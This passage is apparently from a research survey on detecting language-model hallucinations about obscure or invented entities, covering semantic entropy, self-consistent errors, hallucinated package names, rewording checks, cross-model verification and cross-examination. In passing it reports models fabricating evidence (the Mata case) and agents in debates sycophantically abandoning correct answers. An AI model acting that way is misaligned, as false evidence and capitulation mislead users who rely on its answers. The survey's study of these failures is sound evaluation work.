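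Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the work, reports that when the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model said "quite consistently" that he plays chess. A familiarity signal can therefore produce an answer without any underlying knowledge, and that answer may stay the same across samples.

The same thing can happen without intervention. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. The known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them eventually made the model refuse. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model said it couldn't name one. However, the researchers had to change the features far more than they vary naturally, and activating the unfamiliar-name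 features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

This mechanism suggests that the model's recognition of the name is essentially the same in all ten samples, because they start from the same prompt and only the choice of words is random. The model should abstain in nearly every sample if the name is clearly unfamiliar, and answer in nearly every sample if it seems familiar. A mixture suggests that the name is near the boundary. Recognition therefore largely determines a, the share of abstentions, while H depends on how widely the model's guesses are spread when it answers.

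### Telling the obscure from the nonexistent

A familiarity signal is stronger than the disagreement between samples, but it also has trouble telling an obscure name from an invented one. Brzezinka measured how concentrated a model's internal activity was after it read the question but before it started to answer. If aᵢ is the activity of neuron i, its share is pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ², and one measure of concentration is the sum of the squared shares. This sum is 0.01 when activity is spread evenly over 100 neurons and 1 when it is all in a single neuron.

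The better of two such measures needed no sampled answers and separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98, compared with 0.71 to 0.83 for semantic entropy. It separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well (0.97 to 1.00). But it scored only 0.70 to 0.82 between obscure and invented athletes, and Brzezinka suggests that some of this separation could come from the spelling of the invented names. Semantic entropy was better at detecting wrong answers about famous athletes, because a model can recognise a name and still get the facts wrong.

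Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) similarly report in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* that a model's internal state indicates whether its training data included a query. Across 15 types of task, a classifier trained on such states was 84% accurate on average at predicting whether the model would hallucinate. However, an entity that is absent from the training data may still exist, as new drugs and minor athletes show.

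The unknown-entity features also detect entities that the models don't know, which may still exist. Ferrando and colleagues took their entities from Wikidata, so most of the "unknown" ones were real things that the models couldn't describe. The features were also more active for the titles of songs released after the models' training ended.

Abstentions have the same problem. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on invented terms, on rare real terms with at most 15 appearances in a very large text collection, and on common terms with at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and test set, abstention on invented terms correlated at 0.76 with abstention on rare terms, but only at 0.32 with abstention on common ones. They consider this useful because invented terms can stand in for rare ones in tests. But it also means that a model that abstains ten times out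 of ten may have been asked about something real but little known.

The odds that a name is invented rather than obscure can be updated with Bayes' rule:

odds after varied answers = odds before × (chance of varied answers if invented / chance of varied answers if obscure)

If both kinds of name produce varied answers equally often, the fraction is 1 and varied answers don't change the odds that a name is invented. For example, if one in ten of the unfamiliar names that users ask about is invented, about one in ten of those with varied answers will be invented too. Brzezinka's averages suggest that for some models the fraction may even be below 1.

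When a model's answers vary or it often abstains, a system can reasonably tell the user that the model has no reliable information about the name. That would be correct for both the invented and the obscure athletes. To say that something doesn't exist, the system needs an outside source. Building these tests also required databases and web searches to check that the invented names were not real.

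## When a model invents the same thing every time

Methods that look for disagreement between samples miss consistent fabrications, which are invented details that a model repeats in nearly every sample. The more often this happens, the more it limits resampling, and the evidence on how often it happens is much better for real subjects than for invented ones.

### The chance that every sample agrees

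If a model gives a particular invented answer with probability p, the chance that N further samples all repeat it is pᴺ.

| Probability of the invented answer | 3 samples | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 3% | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| 0.8 | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

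Agrawal and colleagues used three samples for references. An invented answer with a probability of 0.8 appears in all three about half the time. Extra samples help with such answers but do little for those with probabilities near 1. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one different answer, a user needs 14 samples at a probability of 0.8, 29 at 0.9 and 299 at 0.99.

One different answer in ten is also a weak warning, because a true answer that the model gives 90% of the time will often produce the same discrete semantic entropy of 0.33. Ten matching answers suggest that p is above about 0.74, because a lower value would produce ten in a row less than 5% of the time. But they can't show whether the model learned a fact or always makes the same guess.

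### Errors that don't shrink as models grow

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are on questions with known answers. The model answered each question once at temperature 0 and fifteen times at temperature 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all sixteen answers entailed each other, they called it a self-consistent error, and they called any other wrong answer an inconsistent error. This definition is strict, since a wrong answer needs a probability of about 0.955 per sample to have an even chance of appearing in all fifteen samples. But the low temperature makes it easier to meet, because it shifts probability towards the most likely answer.

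The table gives the counts on TriviaQA. The last column is the share of all errors that were self-consistent, calculated from the other two.

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
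| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Inconsistent errors fell by more than 60% from the smallest model to the largest in both families. Self-consistent errors rose at first and then stayed between about 3,800 and 6,500. The initial rise probably occurred because the smallest models vary on almost everything. Larger models therefore make fewer errors, but resampling can catch a smaller share of them. The pattern was similar on SciQ, a set of science questions.

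More samples would probably not have exposed many of the remaining errors. When Tan and colleagues increased the number of samples from one to fifteen, self-consistent errors dropped steeply at first but levelled off after about ten samples. This suggests the model repeats most of the remaining errors with a probability very close to 1.

### Where the repeated answer comes from

Tan and colleagues describe two cases in which a model repeated the same mistake, and suggest a likely cause for each. Asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, a model always answered aluminium instead of magnesium. They found the same mistake in blogs and articles, which may have been in the training data. Asked which moon appears when the Earth is between the Moon and the Sun, a model always answered "a new moon" instead of a full moon, probably because the two concepts are easy to confuse. Tan and colleagues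 note that determining the causes would require access to the full training data.

A model learns misconceptions of this kind from text that states them, so they can explain a fabrication about a nonexistent entity only if people have written about the entity as though it were real, as they might about a hoax. Other causes matter more for names that appear nowhere in the training data.

One is resemblance to something real, and the best direct evidence for it comes from software. Programmers install packages, which are ready-made bundles of code, by name from public registries, and models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put about 40,000 programming questions to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and checked the packages they named against the live registries. Depending on the model,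 between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that didn't exist at the time. The models invented 2,282 different names. All five invented the same 104, which were under 5% of the names but 42% of the mentions of invented packages.

Of the 104 names, 54 differ from a real package's name by one character. This suggests that the models tend to invent names close to real ones. But the two registries hold about five million names, so some invented names will be one character away from a real one by chance, and Churilov doesn't report how many.

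Churilov suggests two other reasons why different models invent the same name. Tutorials may refer to a package by an informal name, and several companies may have trained their models on the same tutorials. Models may also extend a naming convention too far. The JavaScript framework Ember has modules with names such as `@ember/service`, which look like separate packages but exist only inside Ember's main package. Churilov didn't test either explanation.

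Each model answered each question only once, so these figures show names recurring across questions and models, not across repeated samples. A name that appears in answers to many different questions would probably also recur if a user repeated one of them, but the study didn't measure this. The recurrence is a security risk because an attacker can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it. About 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, at least one of them with malware. Once a name is registered, finding it in the registry would wrongly suggest that the model's answer was sound.

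Resemblance has the same effect with references. When Agrawal and colleagues asked GPT-4 three times about an invented title that closely resembled a textbook's, it named the textbook's authors each time.

A name or title can also suggest a likely answer. A Polish surname makes "Polish" an easy guess for nationality, and a title about a 19th-century war suggests that the author is a historian. If such a cue makes one answer 95% likely, ten samples will all agree about 60% of the time, even if the model has no information about the person or book. This could explain some of the matching answers that Brzezinka got about invented athletes, but that is a conjecture.

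Some answers are stock fillers that a model uses when it has no information. Earlier examples include dates of 1 January for publications and Joseph Story as the author of Supreme Court opinions. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) looked for default choices by giving models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and telling them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. Shared knowledge can't explain this, since no answer could be right. The test measured agreement between models, not how often one model repeats its own choice, but it does show that models can have built-in preferences among meaningless options.

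### Temperature and training

Low temperature turns a moderate preference into a nearly fixed answer. Suppose three invented authors have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and each name is a single token. At temperature 1, the chance that ten samples all give the first name is about 0.6%. It rises to 9% at temperature 0.5 and 38% at 0.3.

Raising the temperature only partly stops a model from repeating the same answer. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled five answers to each of 50 TruthfulQA questions. All five answers fell into one group for 62% of the questions at temperature 0.3, and for 38% at 1.5. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used five open models and drew 25 answers to each question at temperature 0.7 and 25 more at 1.0. The most common answer differed between the two temperatures in only 2.9% of cases. This is weaker evidence that the samples agree, because the questions had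 only two possible answers and the most common answer can stay the same while its share falls.

Post-training can also narrow a model's range of answers, although the effect varies a lot. Liu asked models 200 TruthfulQA questions ten times each and measured how often all ten answers to a question fell into one group. This happened for 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3 14B, which had only been pretrained, and for 28.5% with the version trained to follow instructions. The rate was 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1.0% for Mistral 7B, both also trained to follow instructions.

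Liu then compared successive stages of training in another model family. The share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after training on example answers, and 4.0% after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour answers that people or other models rated higher. Liu concludes that this last stage causes the narrowing. But those shares amount to zero, three and eight of 200 questions. A different model trained with a similar method reached only 0.5%, so the details of the training seem to matter more than the general method.

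Liu's grouping method may also exaggerate agreement. It counts two answers as the same if they share enough two-character sequences, so it could group "The author is Tomas Verrall" with "The author is Iris Penhallow" because they start with the same words. Liu also grouped answers by embeddings as a check and found even more agreement, but embeddings also tend to group different answers on the same topic. Part of the gap between base and trained models could therefore come from the trained models' more uniform wording.

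When the sampled answers to each question in a set all fall into one group, semantic entropy gives every question a score of 0, so its AUROC on that set is exactly 0.5, regardless of the model or how many of its answers are right. The entropy of the token probabilities still varies from question to question, but its AUROC was only about 0.6 on these questions.

### What the detectors pick up

Tan and colleagues tested whether other detectors do better on self-consistent errors. They used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ. For each pairing of model and dataset, they built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers, one containing only inconsistent errors and the other only self-consistent errors. The table gives the range of AUROC across the eight pairings.

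| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here because the definition selects errors whose samples agree. It often scored below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary a little, which makes them look more suspect than errors that never vary. The results for the other methods are more informative because the definition doesn't prevent those methods from working. P(True)'s score fell by between 0.09 and 0.15 but stayed above chance, though only barely for one model on science questions.

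The probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal state, did best. They were still clearly worse on self-consistent errors, and the drop was usually larger when they were trained on questions from the other set. A model's internal state therefore contains some evidence that a repeated answer is wrong, but less than for answers that vary. Tan and colleagues got better results by adding a probe on a second model, which works because different models seldom make the same self-consistent error.

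Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, argue more generally that detectors respond to consistency, not correctness. They gave multiple-choice questions to 16 open models and varied the prompt, for example by shuffling the answer options or the worked examples. They counted an answer as consistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt led to the same choice at least 80% of the time.

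A question about a pregnant patient who may have Lyme disease illustrates the difference between inconsistent and consistent errors. Llama 3 8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options. The version trained to follow instructions chose tetracycline regardless of the order, which is the wrong answer and has known risks in pregnancy. A single test would have counted the two models' errors as the same.

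The kind of error also depended on the questions. On TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, most errors were persistent. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, a much larger share was random, and for many models more than half of the answers changed with the prompt. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct were both about 35% accurate on Med-HALT, but Llama 2 changed its answer on 61% of the questions and Llama 3 on 31%.

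Ganesh and colleagues then tested four detectors, including one modelled on SelfCheckGPT, on each of three benchmarks. They checked whether the average score differed between right and wrong answers, and whether it differed between consistent and inconsistent ones. The difference by consistency was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 tests, compared with 6 of 12 for correctness. On TruthfulQA, all four detectors separated consistent answers from inconsistent ones, but none separated right answers from wrong ones. This result is expected where most errors are persistent.

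The test has important limits. It compares averages across 16 models, so it shows whether a detector's scores lean in one direction, but not how well the detector ranks individual answers. The four detectors are fairly basic, and the newest models date from 2024. Choosing from a list also differs from inventing an answer, because the model has only a few options. The study measures whether answers stay the same when the prompt changes, whereas resampling repeats the same prompt, and an answer can be stable in one case but not the other.

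### High agreement on hard questions

The largest direct test of agreement is Ding's (2026) audit of 265,000 samples, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* For a course assignment, 53 graduate students each put a set of questions to OpenAI models from the GPT-4.1 family, sampling 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, and from the AIME mathematics competition. Several students usually covered the same question, and each entry in the results is one student's 50 answers from one model to one question.

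On GPQA, GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate. Its most common answer made up 89% of its samples on average and was right in 48% of entries, compared with 82% and 52% for GPT-4.1 mini. A system that accepted every answer with at least 80% agreement would accept GPT-4.1's answer in 77% of entries, and 48% of those answers would be wrong.

On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who asked, so these errors weren't due to random sampling. Ding acknowledges that a few questions may have faulty answer keys, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

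Ding calls GPT-4.1 a frontier model, but it dates from 2025 and doesn't reason at length before answering. A smaller check on Claude models, with 48 questions and ten samples each, found the same tendency. Opus 4.7, the largest, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. High agreement can therefore be a less reliable sign of correctness in one model than in another, even when both come from the same company.

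Part of the agreement comes from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content for only 56% of 48 questions, so some of the agreement came from the model favoring a position in the list. Open questions have no list of options. On AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right in only 17% of entries, but average agreement was also much lower, at 46%. Many of its wrong answers varied from sample to sample, and resampling catches that kind of error well.

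However, models sometimes repeat the same wrong answer to an open question. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 200 samples for each of 128 problems from MATH, another set of competition problems, and looked at those where the most common answer was wrong. Depending on the model, a single wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of the wrong responses. Even if a model never got such a problem right and gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time, ten samples would all give that answer only about a quarter of the time. Repetition at this rate makes resampling less effective but still useful.

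Agreement still gives some information about correctness. In Ding's audit, across all models and question sets, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match. The lowest was for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, where agreement was so high on most questions that it could hardly distinguish between them.

In a comparison of models, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that those which agree more with their own output also repeat more clinical mistakes, a pattern they call the "consistency dilemma". The association held after they controlled for each model's accuracy on medical exam questions. But once they accounted for differences between models, a model's consistency on a particular medical concept no longer predicted how prone it was to mistakes on that concept. The measure may help a hospital compare two models, but it wouldn't help identify which of a model's answers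 are wrong.

The association also depended heavily on one of their twelve tests, in which a model writes an answer with an incomplete justification and then judges it. They acknowledge that a general tendency to say yes could explain some of the consistency they measured. In any case, they measured agreement between writing and judging, which is weak evidence about repeated samples of the same answer.

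### Certain and wrong about known facts

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly. They then placed each question in a slightly different setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and collected the cases where the model answered wrongly. They measured the model's certainty by the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy.

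The cut-off for each measure was the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones, but between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still classed as certain. Training to follow instructions made this worse. About 20% of Mistral's wrong answers had a first-token probability above 0.5, and in the instruction-trained version about 20% were above 0.9.

The confident errors were also partly stable across prompts. Simhi and colleagues compared the errors from the child's prompt with those from a prompt about two students taking a test. For Mistral on TriviaQA, 28% of the confident errors that occurred under either prompt occurred under both. For random sets of errors of the same size, the figure was 5%.

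They deliberately left out errors where the model lacked the right answer, which include errors about invented entities. *HACK* (2025) proposes sorting errors on two separate scales, whether the model has the relevant knowledge and how certain it is. A consistent fabrication about a nonexistent book combines no knowledge with high certainty. Correcting the setting of the question can help the model recover a fact it has learned, but it can't supply the author of a book that doesn't exist.

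### What carries over to invented entities

Apart from the package names and random strings, these experiments mostly used questions about real things. The same arithmetic applies to invented entities, and any score based only on agreement fails for them too. The effects of temperature and training should also carry over, since both change a model's word choices on any subject.

Rates of consistent error on questions about real things may not carry over to invented ones. Misconceptions in the training text can make a model repeat an error about a real thing, but no such text exists for an invented name, which should make consistent fabrication rarer. However, a question about a real thing also has a true answer, which the model often gives instead of the false one. For an invented book, the model can only make something up or abstain, so one strong association, such as a similar title, can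 lead it to give the same invention in most samples.

The little evidence on invented names suggests that models uncommonly repeat the same answer every time when the question is open-ended. In Agrawal and colleagues' published scores, the models gave identical author lists all three times for only 2 of 60 invented titles. But those models date from 2023, and newer ones have had more of the training that can make answers less varied. None of the studies described here measures how often a current model gives the same invented detail in ten or more samples about a name known to be fictitious.

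Probes may work better on invented names than Tan and colleagues' results suggest. Brzezinka's measure of internal activity separated famous athletes from invented ones without any samples, so a model's internal state might show that a name is unfamiliar even when its sampled answers agree. The likely exceptions are invented names that register as familiar because they resemble real ones. The same resemblance could also make the samples agree, so both signals could be misleading. Nobody appears to have tested this.

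Asking for details that are hard to guess from a name, such as an athlete's first club, should still expose many consistent fabrications. But it won't expose all of them. Churilov found that five models invented the same 104 package names, even though a package can have almost any name.

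## Checking with reworded questions, other models and cross-examination

Drawing more samples doesn't expose a false answer that a model gives every time, so some checks reword the question, ask a different model, or have one model cross-examine another. A bigger change is more likely to expose a repeated error, but a second model trained on much of the same text can make the same mistake.

### Rewording the question

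ChatGPT repeatedly denied that 3691 is prime, usually claiming that 7 and 13 divide it. But it answered correctly when the question was reworded as "Is the number 3691 prime?" or "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?" Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) call an error that depends on the question's wording a question-level hallucination. Their method, SAC3, looks for such errors in three stages.

1. A model writes ten questions that mean the same as the original. It then compares each one with the original, and the program drops any that don't match.
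2. The model under test answers each reworded question. A second model, the verifier, answers both the original question and the reworded ones.
3. A model compares each new question and answer with the original pair. The score is 0 if the two pairs mean the same and 1 if they don't.

The method compares question-answer pairs because opposite answers to reworded questions can make the same claim. For example, "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "yes" to "Does any number other than 1 and 3691 divide 3691?"

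If Q is the average score for the reworded questions, M the verifier's score on the original question, and QM its average on the reworded ones, then

final score = Q + λ × (M + QM)

where λ is the weight given to the verifier, normally 1. Suppose the model contradicts its first answer on 7 of 10 rewordings, and the verifier contradicts it on the original question and on 9 of 10 rewordings. The final score is 0.7 + 1 + 0.9, or 2.6 out of a possible 3.

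Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on questions about prime numbers and US senators, like those in the snowballing experiments, and on two sets of open questions. The table compares their checks with plain resampling. The verifier is Guanaco 33B, an open model. In the first two columns, every answer was false, and the figures give the share caught. The last two columns give the AUROC.

| Check | Prime numbers | Senators | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
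|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten samples of the original question | 48.2% | 29.6% | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Reworded questions, same model | 93.2% | 97.0% | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Verifier's answers | 94.4% | 45.6% | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| All combined | 99.4% | 85.6% | 0.870 | 0.772 |

Rewording helped on every set, but the first two columns overstate the benefit. The researchers wrote the false answers themselves, and the right answer was "yes" for every prime-number question and "no" for every senator question. A model that said yes to every reworded question about primes would have scored as a perfect detector. The gains of about 0.07 on the open questions are a better guide. With GPT-4, rewording caught 91.1% of the false answers about primes but only 61.6% of those about senators. Most of the benefit came from the first few rewordings, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that two to four are enough in practice.

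The verifier did badly on the senators because it often refused to answer, and a refusal doesn't contradict the false claim. When an entity doesn't exist, a system that treats the verifier's refusals as neutral discards a useful warning.

Rewording a question also leaves the entity's name unchanged. GPT-4's answers agreed in attributing an invented textbook to Hillier and Lieberman, and they would probably still agree however the question was paraphrased. Ganesh and colleagues similarly found misconceptions that persisted when the prompt changed.

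*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) proposes an explanation for why rewording works only in some cases. Changing a question's keywords helps most when the model has learned the right answer but a competing association leads it to a wrong one. When the model has learned something false, it can repeat the error confidently and consistently, and the most direct check is outside evidence.

### Restating and negating the answer

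If a statement is true, its restatements are true and its negations are false. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to test a model's answers. Its method, MetaQA, first prompts the model for a short answer in a full sentence, such as "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan." The model then generates restatements ("The sport with the highest popularity in Japan is baseball") and negations ("The most popular sport in Japan is not baseball"). In separate prompts, the model answers Yes, No or Not Sure to whether each one is a fact.

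A restatement scores 0 for Yes and 1 for No, a negation scores 1 for Yes and 0 for No, and Not Sure always scores 0.5. For N restatements and M negations,

score = (total for restatements + total for negations) / (N + M)

MetaQA flags an answer that scores 0.5 or more. With equal numbers of restatements and negations, a model that answers yes to everything scores 0.5, so MetaQA still flags the answer. A model that answers "not sure" to every statement also scores 0.5, which is the right outcome for an invented book. But a model that answers yes to every restatement of its invented author and no to every negation scores 0, so MetaQA misses the fabrication.

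Yang and colleagues tested four models on 1,582 questions, more than half of them from TruthfulQA. On average over three question sets, MetaQA caught 50% of GPT-4o's false answers, and 70% of the answers it flagged were false. SelfCheckGPT caught 31%, and 63% of the answers it flagged were false. MetaQA's F1 was higher than SelfCheckGPT's by 0.15 to 0.37, depending on the model.

The comparison with MetaQA may be unfair to SelfCheckGPT. Yang and colleagues set the temperature of all models to 0.1 but also report that SelfCheckGPT worked best at 0.5, so it is unclear which setting they used for it in the main test. At 0.1, repeated answers would hardly vary, so SelfCheckGPT would find few inconsistencies. MetaQA worked better at lower temperatures, since its variation comes from the restatements and negations.

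Even so, MetaQA missed about half of GPT-4o's errors. Its questions also name the invented thing and ask for confirmation, as direct queries do. None of its three question sets is devoted to invented entities, although one, FreshQA, includes questions with false premises.

### Comparing answers from different models

A second model won't necessarily repeat the first one's mistakes. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) found that whether an error repeats or varies across answers to the same prompt depends on the model. One model may therefore consistently name one invented author while another consistently names a different one.

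*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) applies semantic entropy to the pooled answers of several models. If one model names Eleanor Whitcombe as the author of the invented *Almanac* in all five of its answers, and another names Tomas Verrall in all five, each model's entropy is 0 but the pooled answers have an entropy of 0.69. Pooling beat the single-model version for many combinations of models.

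Pooling treats disagreement within a model and between models alike. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) measure the two separately in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. They compute how similar a model's answers are to each other and to other models' answers, and use the gap as a second measure of uncertainty. If a model's answers have a similarity of 0.95 to each other but only 0.40 to those of other models, the gap is 0.55. Adding this gap to the self-consistency score gave better results with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten long-answer tasks. The gap was most useful where a model was confidently wrong.

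*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) uses a weighted average instead:

score = (1 − λ) × disagreement within the model + λ × disagreement with a second model

This simple combination came close to the performance of an oracle method, which the paper uses as a reference for the best achievable result.

How well such checks work depends on how often models share self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. Tan and colleagues counted how many of Qwen 2.5 7B's self-consistent errors recurred as self-consistent errors in another model.

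| Second model | TriviaQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 13.6% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 14.2% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.4% | 15.9% |

The highest overlap was 28.7%, with a larger model from the same family. This count probably understates the problem because it excludes cases where the second model gives the same wrong answer in most samples but not all. In those cases, a detector that compares one answer from each model would usually find agreement.

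### Reading a second model's internal state

Tan and colleagues also built a detector that uses a second model without asking it the question. They give the verifier the question together with the first model's answer, then train a small classifier on the verifier's hidden state. Another classifier reads the first model's own hidden state. If s_M is the error score from the first model and s_V the one from the verifier, the combined score is

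score = (1 − λ) × s_M + λ × s_V

They chose λ on a separate set of questions, although 0.5 also gave good results with every verifier they tried.

For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.73 to 0.83 when the classifiers had trained on TriviaQA, and from 0.79 to 0.87 when they had trained on SciQ. Across the eight pairings of model and question set, the AUROC rose by between 0.05 and 0.10 when the classifiers had trained on the other set. Inconsistent errors mostly became a little easier to detect too.

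Larger verifiers worked better, and so did verifiers from a different family, which fits the overlap figures. For Qwen 2.5 7B on TriviaQA, the score on self-consistent errors was 0.87 without a verifier, 0.94 with Qwen 2.5 72B and 0.95 with Llama 3.1 70B. A 3-billion-parameter verifier added at most 0.02.

The method needs labelled examples and access to the internal states of both models. A developer who can read only the verifier's states could use s_V alone (λ = 1). But for an invented name, the verifier's state may show only that the name is unfamiliar.

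A verifier can also judge the answer in words. In *PROVE* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, pooled AUROC was 0.821 when GPT-5.4 checked the answers and 0.726 when each model checked its own. Models in *Verification Mirage* also accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors. But in *PROVE*, GPT-5.4 reached 0.801 on its own answers, while the other three models reached 0.642 to 0.648 on theirs. Much of the gain from using a separate checker probably came from GPT-5.4 being better at checking.

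### Cross-examination

Lawyers test a witness by asking related questions until the answers conflict. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, apply this to language models. One model, the examinee, makes a claim, and another, the examiner, questions it. The two can be the same model with different prompts. The procedure has three stages:

1. The examiner receives the claim and writes a first set of questions, which the examinee answers one at a time.
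2. The examiner reads the answers and decides whether it needs to ask more. This repeats until it has no further questions or reaches a limit of five rounds.
3. The examiner concludes that the claim is correct or incorrect. If it gives neither verdict, the method rejects the claim.

Suppose the claim is that Eleanor Whitcombe, an imaginary novelist, wrote *The Beekeeper's Almanac of Lost Harbours*. The examiner asks when she was born, and the examinee answers 1951. Asked about her first novel, it answers "*The Salt Road*, published in 1964." The examiner then asks what she did before she became a novelist, and the examinee answers that she taught history for ten years. Someone born in 1951 could not have taught for ten years before publishing a novel in 1964, so the answers can't all be true, and the examiner rejects the claim.

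No question in this exchange was asked twice, so there were no repeated answers to compare. Cross-examination can find a conflict between details, even if the model would repeat each one every time. But the conflict concerns her life, not who wrote the book, and it wouldn't show that she doesn't exist.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on about 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. LAMA and PopQA contain simple facts about people, places and works. The table shows the results when ChatGPT examined its own claims three times and the majority verdict counted. Recall is the share of false claims that it rejected. The last column gives the recall when ChatGPT was asked "Are you sure?" instead.

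| Question set | False claims | Precision | Recall | Recall of "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 19.1% | 86.6% | 75.8% | 25.2% |
| TriviaQA | 22.8% | 84.5% | 80.8% | 17.9% |
| Natural Questions | 46.7% | 82.3% | 76.1% | 29.1% |
| PopQA | 54.4% | 87.0% | 84.0% | 35.7% |

Cross-examination caught two to four times as many false claims as the simple question, with similar or better precision. The precision on LAMA is impressive because fewer than one claim in five was false. With GPT-3 as both examiner and examinee, precision was 79% to 83% and recall 71% to 78%. When ChatGPT examined the much weaker LLaMA 7B, precision was 80% to 88% and recall 74% to 77%.

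Cohen and colleagues credit the follow-up questions with much of this, but their results make that uncertain. With GPT-3, removing the follow-ups lowered F1 by 5 to 10 points compared with taking the majority of three examinations, but by only 0.2 to 3.9 points compared with a single examination. If the version without follow-ups also used a single examination, most of the 5 to 10 point drop came from losing the majority vote.

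Cohen and colleagues also read 96 examinations. Examiners often reworded the claim, asked about things that would have to be true if it were, or asked for evidence. In about 80% of the cases where an examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had answered at least one of its questions wrongly. For example, GPT-3 or ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight corners (it has six), and repeated the number when asked. They suggest that the model may hold a set of false beliefs that support each other.

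Cross-examination may make a model more likely to support its own claims about an invented person, because the prompts include the earlier questions and answers. The examinee can fit each new detail to its story, much as a snowballing error grows. An examiner could avoid this by asking some questions in fresh sessions, as factored chain-of-verification does, but those questions would have to make sense without the earlier answers. Asking for evidence is also a weak check when the examinee can't search. In the *Mata* case, for example, ChatGPT supplied false evidence.

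Cohen and colleagues also had models write false claims on purpose, and ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of them. Some were absurd, such as a claim that Fontenay is in Antarctica, so the test is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT rejects plausible fabrications.

### Debates between models

In later versions, several agents, each a copy of a model with its own prompt, exchange arguments about a claim before voting. *MAD-Fact* (2025) gives its agents roles such as Scientist, Critic and News Author. In one of its examples, three agents begin with the same wrong answer, one changes its position in the second round, and the group ends up with the right answer.

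The same pressure can also lead agents to abandon right answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that an agent is most likely to do this when no other agent agrees with it. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) describes this as sycophancy between agents, where one agent agrees excessively with another instead of doing its job in the debate. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small Qwen model judged answers together. When they disagreed at first, the agent with the right verdict gave it up in 35% to 40% of cases. Accuracy was 87.0% after debate, compared with 87.8% for the model alone. Replacing two of the copies with weaker models lowered accuracy after debate to 84.5%.

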